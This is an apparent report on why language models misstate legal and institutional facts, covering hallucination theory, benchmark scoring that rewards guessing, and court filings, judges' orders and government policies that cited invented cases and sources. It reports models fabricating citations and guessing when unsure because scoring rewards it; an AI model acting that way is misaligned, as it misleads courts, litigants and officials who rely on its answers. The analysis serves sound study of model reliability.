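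Researchers could fairly easily test whether a model favors its own developer when it describes the law. The AI Act sets the same basic duties for every company whose general-purpose model may pose systemic risk. Researchers could ask models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI what the Act requires of each company, and grade the answers against the same list of duties. If all the models left out a duty for one company, the cause would probably be something about that company or its coverage in the training text. If only that company's own model left it out, that would suggest favoritism.

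## Why models get legal and institutional facts wrong

Favoritism could explain only errors about AI companies. Models have also misstated a Missouri camping ban, Alaska's rules on food-stamp debts and the name of the German chancellor, and those errors have more ordinary causes. Some facts are too rare in the training text for a model to learn. Others have changed or closely resemble other facts. Developers have also mostly graded models in ways that reward guessing.

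### Rare facts

A model can get some facts right without having seen them, because they follow a pattern. GPT-4 never misnamed the court in questions about Supreme Court cases, since the citation identifies it. Other facts are arbitrary, such as the number of Colorado's 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, which can't be inferred from the act's content.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often a model gets arbitrary facts wrong. The limit applies to a *base model*, which has learned from the training corpus but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Roughly, the model's error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

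Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that give the day and month on which a public agency opened:

| Agencies | Sentences about each | Sentences in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 famous agencies | 20 | 60 |
| 10 lesser-known agencies | 2 | 20 |
| 20 obscure agencies | 1 | 20 |

Twenty of the 100 sentences are about an agency that appears only once, so the *singleton rate* is 20%. A model could memorize those twenty sentences, but they set the limit because they indicate how many agencies the corpus left out. Kalai and colleagues build on a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Here, about one question in five would concern an agency that the corpus never mentions. The model could only guess among 365 dates, and it would almost always be wrong.

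The full formula, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and *m* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a date. With only 100 sentences, the third term alone exceeds 600%, so the formula sets no useful limit. With a million sentences and the same singleton rate, the limit is 20 − 0.5 − 11.8, or about 8%, before subtracting *δ*. With 100 million it is about 18%. There are surely far fewer than 100 million sentences about the opening dates of agencies. Turing's estimate is a better guide than the formula for a small set of facts like this one.

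The last term, *δ*, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is, meaning how far the probabilities it gives to statements are from the right ones. A base model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its *δ* would be large. Ordinary training pushes *δ* toward zero, because a badly calibrated model predicts text less well. The errors therefore come from doing the training task well. Later training can still teach a model to decline to answer, so the theorem doesn't show that chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

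The formula also assumes that people ask about each agency as often as the training text mentions it. In the example, the three famous agencies account for 60% of the sentences but are only 3 of the 33 agencies. Someone who picked an agency at random from a government directory would get an obscure one much more often than the formula assumes. That is probably one reason models did so badly on Dahl and colleagues' randomly drawn court decisions, and why their error rates on Supreme Court cases fell sharply only for the most prominent tenth.

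Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. By contrast, large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

### Old text and new text

A fact can be common in the training corpus and still be out of date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. A model's *effective cutoff* is the month whose versions it predicts best, which can be much earlier than the cutoff its developer reports.

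The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from around the middle of 2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. This happened because web pages collected in 2023 include many copies of pages as they stood years earlier, going back to 2016, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but the model still best predicted versions from around January 2020 because other websites had copied the text.

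Cheng and colleagues also found an example of how to avoid the problem. The developers of a corpus called the Pile had included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it matched that month. Without the extra copies, the effective cutoff moved earlier. A developer could do the same with statutes by repeating the text currently in force. All the models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and companies that keep their training data secret may already do something like this.

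Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a model for tax advice when its advertised cutoff is in 2023 but its version of the tax code dates from 2022. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that advertised cutoffs are hard to interpret even without this mismatch, and warns that a model with search may not recognize that a question depends on the date.

Training data probably also covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, because people keep writing about a law for years after it passes. Colorado's move to June 30, for instance, had only a few months of coverage by the end of 2025. Cheng and colleagues did not measure this effect, so it remains an inference.

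In the Chinese test, models mostly made the opposite error, applying the 2021 Civil Code to disputes that the older statutes governed. By the time of the test, the new code had been in force for several years and lawyers had written a great deal about it. Both results may mean that a model tends toward whichever version has the most text about it, although the errors in the Chinese test could also come from treating every question as one about current law.

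### References that look alike

A case citation such as "997 F.2d 762" follows a format that is easy to learn, but its numbers are arbitrary, so a model can write a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist. Colorado's three AI bills, 24-205, 25B-004 and 26-189, all changed the same part of the state's code, so almost any sentence about one of them would look plausible with another's number.

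Kalai and colleagues also show that a model's error rate when it writes statements is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts an even mix of true and false statements, apart from small corrections. A model that sorted 10% of statements wrongly would therefore make errors in about 20% or more of the statements it wrote. Facts that are hard to tell apart are likely to raise the sorting error rate, and so the minimum error rate in writing.

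There is little direct evidence that models make mistakes because names or terms are similar. Similar wording probably led Lexis+ AI to confuse the "moral wrong doctrine" with moral turpitude, but that is a single example. There appears to be no published test of whether models make more mistakes about agencies and bills with near-identical names than about those with distinctive ones.

### Proposals and commentary

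People start writing about a law long before it passes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU passed a different text in 2024, so for three years accurate articles about the proposal described rules that later changed. Two of the research teams that tested models on the Act linked to the 2021 proposal as if it were the law. Commentary can also spread terms that the law doesn't use, such as "limited risk".

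Such text is plausibly more common in training corpora than the enacted text, because many law firms publish summaries and each is quick to write. No published study seems to have counted it. Researchers could apply Cheng and colleagues' method to this question by measuring whether an open model better predicts the 2021 proposal or the 2024 act, using only the passages that differ.

Commentary also helps, because most of it is right and repeats a law's main points in plainer words. Models answering from memory did well on the AI governance exam, which would be hard to explain if commentary mostly misled them. Commentary probably misleads them mainly on details that changed between the proposal and the final text. The same weakness lets errors in other machine-written pages reach later models.

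### Why guessing pays

Rarity and outdated text explain why a model lacks a fact, but the way tests are scored may explain why it answers anyway. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer is worth 0, so always guessing gives the highest expected score.

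Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is certain of 50 answers and right about all of them. It has a 60% chance of being right on 30 others and a 10% chance on the last 20. The table compares three ways of answering when a wrong answer loses no points, one point, or three points.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | **70** | 40 | −20 |
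| Decline the 20 least certain | 68 | 12 | 20 | 68 | **56** | 32 |
| Answer only when certain | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

The model knows the same things in every row, but the best policy changes with the penalty. In general, if a wrong answer costs *λ* points, a guess pays off only when the chance of being right is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*). With a penalty of 1, that threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions to each question. (They pair a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

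"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination would have little influence. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and the paper puts much of the blame on tests that the whole field uses. Developers also choose what to reward in training. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, made this point when it launched its own benchmark. It wrote that when errors aren't penalized, models "(and the labs training them)" have an incentive to attempt every question.

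Two models with the same knowledge can differ a lot in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the people, places and other subjects correctly. Llama gave false descriptions 30% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined much more often. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini each declined about half of the questions, which makes them much less useful to someone who needs an answer.

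### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis's benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), asks difficult factual questions from six fields, including law, without giving models documents or search. Models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark appeared, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

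The benchmark measures guessing with a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on this version, at 4%. The other figures below are calculated from the net scores and accuracy that the page gives for some leading models.

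| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | about 66% | about 18% | about half |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, but also more than four times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Carbon. Which is better depends on whether the user can check the answers. A lawyer with a database may prefer the model with more right answers, while someone without a lawyer is probably better off with the one that declines to answer.

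OpenAI's models have also guessed a lot. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate on the original set of questions was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. The drop shows that a developer can reduce guessing without teaching the model many new facts. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

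Fable 5.1's guess rate of 69% is measured only on the third of the questions that it did not answer correctly, and the questions are deliberately hard.

The company has since built the incentive into its ranking of models. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% of the overall index and not guessing for 5%. This weighting still favors caution. The three policies in the example above would score 7.0, 9.9 and 10.0 out of 15 points.

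### When the right authority is missing

*Commit or Abstain?* tested the same tendency on legal questions in October 2026. Each question shows a passage from a US court opinion that cites a case, but leaves out the description of what that case decided. The model has to choose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the list has a similar description from another case in place of the right one, plus the option that none of them fits.

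Six generative models still chose a description in 38% to 86% of those questions. Picking one of the six options at random would have done so 83% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini, at 86%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, at 81%, did about as badly as chance. In one question, a passage about the remedies a court can offer on appeal cites *In re Bernal*. All six models picked a description about untimely requests for a remedy, which came from a different case.

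When the right description was on the list, the same models wrongly chose "none" less than 8% of the time. In legal research, they would therefore rarely decline to answer when the right authority was available, but they would often supply a wrong one when it was not. A model in a research tool faces a similar situation when the tool's search misses the relevant case.

The result is limited evidence about the best systems because the six models were mostly cheap, running at their lowest reasoning settings, and the most expensive, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did best. The replacements resembled the missing descriptions about as closely as the ordinary wrong options did. The experiment did not vary that resemblance, so it can't show how much of the error came from similar wording.

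It also tested *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong description for 30% of the questions that had no right one, but it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that had one. Combining two models worked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong description on 18.4% of all questions. Accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed reduced this to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person for review even though the right description was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

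Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary look-up. If it is ten times worse, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less. No one has measured this ratio for legal research, and a person without a lawyer would probably set it differently from a large firm.

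### Are governance facts especially error-prone?

These causes all apply outside law too. Most people's birthdays also appear rarely in training data, and right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess about chemistry as much as one about Colorado law. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggests that error rates should differ between types of fact. This is a reason to expect more errors about obscure agencies than about famous ones, but we can infer little from it about governance as a whole.

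The few comparisons between subjects mostly don't support the claim that models are especially inaccurate about law. AA-Omniscience covers law as one of its six fields, but Artificial Analysis publishes scores by field only after rescaling them within each field. Readers can tell from these scores that Claude 4.1 Opus led on law in 2025, while GPT-5.1 led on business and Grok 4 on health, but not whether law is harder than health. Outsiders can't work that out from the 600 public questions, which are too few for reliable results by field.

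Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research papers and science, but not law, and found no clear difference in hallucination between the subjects. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) sorts real conversations into 21 topics and reports hallucination rates of 60% for mathematics, 60% for dates and calendar information, and 0% for a topic that combined philosophy, definitions and legal concepts. The percentages suggest that many of the topics contained only a few dozen conversations. If the topic that included legal concepts had 30, a true rate as high as about 10% could have produced no errors. Explaining a legal term is also much easier than identifying which version of a statute applies. The 60% for dates may be more relevant to governance, where many answers depend on a date.

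Hung's test of national AI figures supports the same conclusion. The models were more accurate on regulation than on any other subject, though guessing raised their accuracy there.

Error rates vary more within law than they are known to vary between law and other subjects, and a single rate for "legal facts" would hide that variation. In the Japanese bar exam study, references to precedents were false more than four times as often as references to statutes. The models cited the Code of Criminal Procedure least often of any subject, and 41.4% of those references were false, the highest rate. This fits the idea that rarity in training text raises error rates, although the study counted how often the models cited the code, not how often it appears in that text.

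Two further points suggest that models are not unusually unreliable on facts about governance. First, a great deal has been written about famous laws. Models can describe the main rules of the EU AI Act, one of the most discussed regulations in the world, from memory, so the risk of error is greater for a state's unemployment code or a small regulator. Second, search removes much of the gap in reliability. With search, the leading proprietary models invented almost no sections of Thai law. In the Japanese study, every model hallucinated less often when the prompt included legal provisions along with worked examples.

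Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever search finds no clear answer. Consistent with this, ChatGPT often answered from memory in the Vals AI test when it failed to find documents. Search can also return outdated pages, and there are many of these about famous laws.

The best argument that models are especially likely to get legal and institutional facts wrong is that these facts change, unlike a fact such as Einstein's birthday. About half of the Thai court decisions in NitiBench+ cite a section that lawmakers have since rewritten or repealed. Software versions and sports results also change quickly, so the problem is not unique to governance. But general tests of factual knowledge hardly measure it. When Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience in 2025, fewer than 2% of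 its questions had answers that first became available that year.

A fair test would compare changed and unchanged facts that are equally common in a training corpus, in law and in several other subjects. If changed facts cause similar numbers of errors across subjects, models would be getting governance wrong because so many of its facts change. If changed legal facts still cause more errors, something specific to law would also be contributing, perhaps that old and new versions of a rule share the same name and number.

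## Invented sources in court records and government documents

A false answer from a chatbot usually misleads only the person who asked, but it can mislead many more people if someone copies it into a court filing, a judge's order or a government policy. In the best-known example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a response, and the response cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

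P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, described how the invented decisions got past two lawyers. Schwartz could not practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1. LoDuca read it for style and looked up none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. Castel couldn't find several of the cases either, and in April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. By then Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and failed to find it, but he testified that he had never thought ChatGPT could make up a case.

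The clerk of the appeals court that supposedly decided "Varghese" confirmed that it was not genuine. The opinion names three real judges, but one of them sits on a different court. Its docket number and its reference to a printed volume belong to other cases. It also cites at least six decisions that do not exist as cited, and Mata's filing repeated one of them.

On May 25, the lawyers began to admit what had happened. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 in total. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of a decision. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca objected.

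### The fake case in legal databases

Castel attached a copy of "Varghese" to his ruling, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian's account, the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both added the ruling with the full text of the fake case. They also turned the citations in the fake case into links, although several of the cited cases were invented too. Within a few days, both had replaced the text of the fake case with an image and added disclaimers. Lawyers can still read it, but its sentences should no longer come up in a text search.

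Both databases now put a warning above rulings that discuss invented citations, and their policy is not to link those citations. The reference for an invented case often points to a real one, so a link would make the citation look genuine. For example, the reference for "Varghese", 925 F.3d 1339, falls within the pages of *J.D. v. Azar*, an unrelated decision. Both databases have occasionally linked fake cases by mistake, and in June 2026 Lexis was introducing a system meant to prevent this.

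According to the librarian, only one other court had cited "Varghese" by then, and it did so as an example of the danger. That is a good result, but few other fake cases get as much attention. "Varghese" is the most notorious one, and the librarian emailed the databases about it the morning after the ruling.

### Counting the cases that courts notice

The hallucination database kept by Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, grew about twentyfold in eighteen months.

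| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| May 29, 2026 | 1,502 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The two earliest figures come from the programmer Simon Willison (2025) and Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The latest comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Of the 2,203 cases listed in October, 1,264 were from 2026.

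These totals are not an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. A case also enters the database only if somebody notices the error, a court finds or implies that the material was hallucinated, and Charlotin learns of the decision. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Each filing counts once, however many invented cases it contains.

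Suppose people file 100,000 documents written with AI, one in 100 contains an invented case, and courts report half of these. The database would gain 500 entries. If only one in 200 documents contained an invented case but people filed twice as many, the database would still gain 500. If judges also became more alert and reported three quarters of the errors, it would gain 750, even though the models' error rate had halved.

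Robert's quarterly case counts for 2026 have been falling, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. That may be right, but the latest quarters are probably incomplete. Around May, Charlotin told Scientific American (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the number had leveled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. The totals for the first two quarters are now higher than that, so some decisions seem to reach the database months late. Courts also rule weeks or months after a filing, so part of any fall in 2026 reflects documents from 2025.

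In early June 2026, Charlotin's database listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797, which gives some idea of how much any one list misses. The three use somewhat different criteria, but most of the gap between Charlotin and Westlaw comes from state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases and Westlaw 152. State court rulings are probably harder to collect. Charlotin says the database covers the United States well because US court information is more accessible, so the large American share is weak evidence that Americans make more of these errors.

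Hicks (2026), a librarian, reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, and puts their share of the US cases at about 60%. Some entries show that expertise and expensive tools do not always prevent these errors. In one, a lawyer who had used Lexis+ AI filed an invented case and two misdescribed ones, and told the court that LexisNexis advertised hallucination-free citations. In another, Anthropic's side in a copyright suit filed an expert's statement that cited a real article under a title and authors that Claude had made up. In a separate case in Israel, people suing without a lawyer quoted a judge's earlier ruling to the same judge, who could see that the quotation was not in it.

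Charlotin says of the total, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered". The UNC librarian finds it "somewhat chilling" that the lists contain only the people who got caught. Both can be right, because a couple of thousand decisions worldwide is very few next to the number of documents courts receive, and the number of undetected errors could be small or very large.

### Orders that judges signed

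An invented case does more harm in a judge's order than in a lawyer's brief, because the order decides someone's rights. An invented case can easily end up in an order because, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains, judges in many US state courts commonly sign orders drafted by one side's lawyer.

Cases invented by a language model seem to have ended up in a court order in a Georgia divorce. The husband told the court that he could not find his wife, so it let him publish a notice of the suit instead of delivering the papers to her. She had moved to Texas, and later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused, relying on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had cited both and appears to have drafted the order.

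In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the wife's brief on appeal pointed out that the trial court's order cited fake cases. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant. One of the invented ones supported a request that the wife pay the lawyer's fees. Judge Watkins (2025), writing for the appeals court, canceled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the legal maximum. Appeals courts normally presume that a trial court followed the law, so it was hard for the wife to win without a transcript of the hearing. The court held that the fake citations overcame that presumption. It made no finding about who had put them in the order.

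A footnote in the decision misuses an error rate. According to the footnote, 73% of the citations in the brief were bogus, which is consistent with the use of a general-purpose language model because researchers had found that such models hallucinate at least 75% of the time about a court's core ruling. Dahl and colleagues got the 75% figure by asking models about randomly drawn cases, which doesn't measure how many citations in a brief would be false. There was better evidence that the brief was machine-written, such as a fee request based on a case that nobody could find.

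In May 2026, Georgia's highest court dealt with a similar order in a murder case. Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for chasing and shooting an unarmed driver after a hit-and-run. When she asked for a new trial, a prosecutor used AI software to draft the state's brief opposing the request and a proposed order denying it, and did not check the citations. Law & Crime reports that the proposed order was 37 pages long and the one the judge issued on September 12, 2025 was 33. Somebody had therefore edited the draft, but false citations remained in the issued order.

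The false citations came to light about six months later, when Chief Justice Nels Peterson asked the prosecutor about them at oral argument, an exchange that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) also covered. The prosecutor at first denied knowing of them. After the court listed nine false or misattributed citations in the order, the prosecutor admitted to twelve more in the state's trial court filings and withdrew nine from its appeal brief, according to the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*. The court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. It also canceled the order and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written. The justices did not decide whether Payne deserves a new trial, and wrote that the episode had sidetracked them from that question.

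Judges' staff have also made such errors. In 2025, US federal judges Henry Wingate and Julien Neals each withdrew a ruling after litigants found mistakes in it. Wingate's July 20 order had paused a Mississippi law against diversity programs in public schools, and Neals's decision was in a New Jersey securities case. FedScoop reports that the rulings contained misquotations and named parties who were not in the cases. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* traces the Mississippi errors to a law clerk who had used the AI search tool Perplexity. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT in violation of the judge's policy. Neals told the Senate that the draft "was released in error — human error", according to Reuters (2025).

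Courts disagree about what to do when a decision relies on fake authorities but might still be right. In the case behind the Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani*, a trial court dismissed an objection in August 2025 by relying on four judgments that do not exist. The losing side challenged the decision in the High Court, which recognized the judgments as AI-generated, added a word of caution and upheld the decision on its merits.

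In February 2026, India's Supreme Court took up the case, in which a trial court had cited fake AI-generated judgments. It said that relying on such judgments "would be a misconduct", according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct*. In May it asked the national lawyers' council for an expert committee. A litigant had supplied the judgments, according to Shrivastava's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026). The court was stricter in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), where a company law tribunal had relied on invented precedent. It set aside both the tribunal's judgment and the judgment on appeal to protect the integrity of the process.

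Starting again seems fairer than the High Court's approach. A party who loses on invented law has not had a proper first hearing, and the Georgia appeals court found that it could not meaningfully review such an order. But starting again can take the parties months longer, and the losing side in the High Court did get a decision from a court that knew the citations were fake.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

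Invented sources have also appeared in a government's plans for regulating AI. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment on March 25, 2026. The government published it in the official gazette on April 10, with comments due by June 10, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). The draft proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority, along with tax breaks and grants for companies.

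News24 then found that several academic journals cited in the draft were fictitious. On April 26, sixteen days after the draft was published, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal after internal checks confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources. According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), Malatsi said "the most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

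The formal withdrawal took much longer. ITWeb (2026) reports that the notice appeared in a gazette dated June 12, two days after the original deadline for comments. By then the department had suspended two officials while it investigated. It planned to send a revised draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and to publish it in January 2027.

ITWeb reported up to six hallucinated references in South Africa's draft artificial intelligence policy. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. The two figures are consistent if the policy cited no more than about 60 academic sources.

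The fake references don't establish that AI tools generated the policy itself, although DLA Piper writes that they suggested this. Officials could have written the text and asked a chatbot only for supporting literature. No one showed that the draft misdescribed the law either. DLA Piper's summary lists the South African statutes that the policy would have put into effect, such as the data protection act, and reports no errors in how the draft describes them. Its criticisms concern the policy's substance, such as who would pay for a proposed "AI insurance superfund".

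The fake references damaged the draft's credibility because readers could no longer assume anyone had checked the rest. They also delayed the policy by at least nine months, measured from its first publication to its planned republication. A chatbot that now tells a company to register with South Africa's AI Regulatory Authority would be describing a body that existed only in a withdrawn proposal.

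### Footnotes in a US health program

In the South African case, nobody identified a proposal that depended on the fake sources, but in a US case, fake sources supported a condition for receiving public money. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Every funded program would have to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Congress had reserved 75% of the money for programs that rigorous evaluation had already proven effective, yet HHS acknowledged in the notices that there were almost no national standards for teaching body literacy.

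The notices cited seven studies on the subject. Two counties and two organizations sued in July, and one of their attorneys, Kate Talmor, checked each citation. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports her findings. Two of the articles do not exist. Three other citations name real researchers but the wrong journals, and the similar articles those researchers did publish don't support the claims. One of those articles is about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. Talmor did not challenge the other two citations. Crosscheck's statement that five of the seven "were not real" overstates its own list.

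Judge Christopher Cooper used Talmor's findings in an August 19 ruling. He wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions", which is "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That is not a finding that HHS had used AI. The legal problem would be the same if an employee had made up the references, because an agency cannot impose conditions on grants without a reasonable explanation. Cooper added that HHS is entitled to its own views on preventing teen pregnancy.

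### Who finds the errors

In most of these cases, the person who found the false sources worked outside the office that issued the document and had a reason to check. Avianca's lawyers wanted the suit dismissed, the wife in Georgia wanted her case reopened, and Talmor wanted to stop the grant conditions. The lawyer who signed, the judge or the Cabinet should have caught the errors first but did not. An error is therefore most likely to survive when nobody has a motive to check, for example when a tenant does not answer an eviction suit or when journalists ignore a dull policy paper.

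Scientific American points out that court errors are comparatively easy to track because proceedings are public and lawyers face sanctions. Mistakes in an agency's internal memos would be much harder to find, so the small number of known government cases doesn't mean such errors are rare.

Warnings help only somewhat. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised in a filing to stop citing invented cases and then did it again in the next sentence. In an experiment at Boston University, students checked ChatGPT's summaries of academic sources more if they had been told that the summaries were often bad. A similar warning about its mathematics made no significant difference. Some students said they trusted it with mathematics, and some said the time limit had kept them from checking.

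Courts have adopted new rules that vary in strictness. The Superior Court of Cherokee County, near Atlanta, now requires people to disclose AI use in motions, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026). Disclosure helps a judge decide which filings to check, but it does not verify their citations. Florida's highest court instead requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

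The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the two federal judges also changed their procedures. Neals banned clerks and interns from drafting with AI, which would not catch a fake case that a lawyer had put in a brief. Wingate requires staff to print every cited case and attach it to the draft, which would catch any case that doesn't exist, whoever introduced it, and let a second reader check whether the draft describes the real cases accurately.

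### What stays in the record

Removing a faulty ruling from the public docket can make its errors impossible to study. After Wingate and Neals withdrew their rulings, Senator Charles Grassley asked them to put the originals back on the docket to preserve a transparent history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

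Court decisions that document invented citations also reproduce them. The Georgia Court of Appeals listed the bogus cases in an appendix, and the state's Supreme Court printed the full reference for "Bryant v. State", which appears not to exist. A person who reads either decision will understand that the cases are fake, but a search tool that splits documents into passages may not make this clear. In the Indian Supreme Court's order, one paragraph lists the four invented judgments as decisions on which the trial court relied, and only the next paragraph mentions the objection that they are fake. A tool that retrieved only the first paragraph would give a model four complete citations from a genuine order of the country's highest court, with nothing to show that the cases do not exist.

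## How generated errors reach the training data of later models

A false statement written by one model can reach the training data of a later one in several steps. A site publishes the statement, and other sites may copy or reword it. A *crawler*, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, collects these pages, and the developer of a new model filters them. If the statement remains after filtering, the new model may learn it. A search tool can bypass this process by retrieving the page as soon as it is online. Researchers have good evidence for several of these steps separately, but much less for the whole sequence. The best-documented error to reach commercial models through their training data is a nonsense phrase from scientific papers, which came from a scanning mistake rather than a model.

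### Experts who do not exist

In spring 2026, a website called News-USA Today, which is not the newspaper USA Today, quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF says none of them exists. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published a story on June 9 that quoted a nonexistent EFF executive director, "Jared Cohen". EFF describes the site as one of many that hallucinate or fabricate EFF staff, but it did not establish that a model wrote these articles.

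A page like this gets simple institutional facts wrong, such as who works for an organization and who leads it, in the same format that real news sites use to report them correctly. Invented quotes from real people are harder to catch. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the Pink Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* describes several sites that attributed made-up statements to Emily Bell, director of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Anyone who looked up Bell's name and job would find both correct. One of the articles also carried the name of a real journalist who had nothing to do with it.

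These cases don't show that the sites copied from one another, since each could have generated its errors independently. But corrections do get copied, as when the technology blog Techdirt republished EFF's denial in June 2026. A search for one of the invented names could now find the denial on either site.

### How much web text models write

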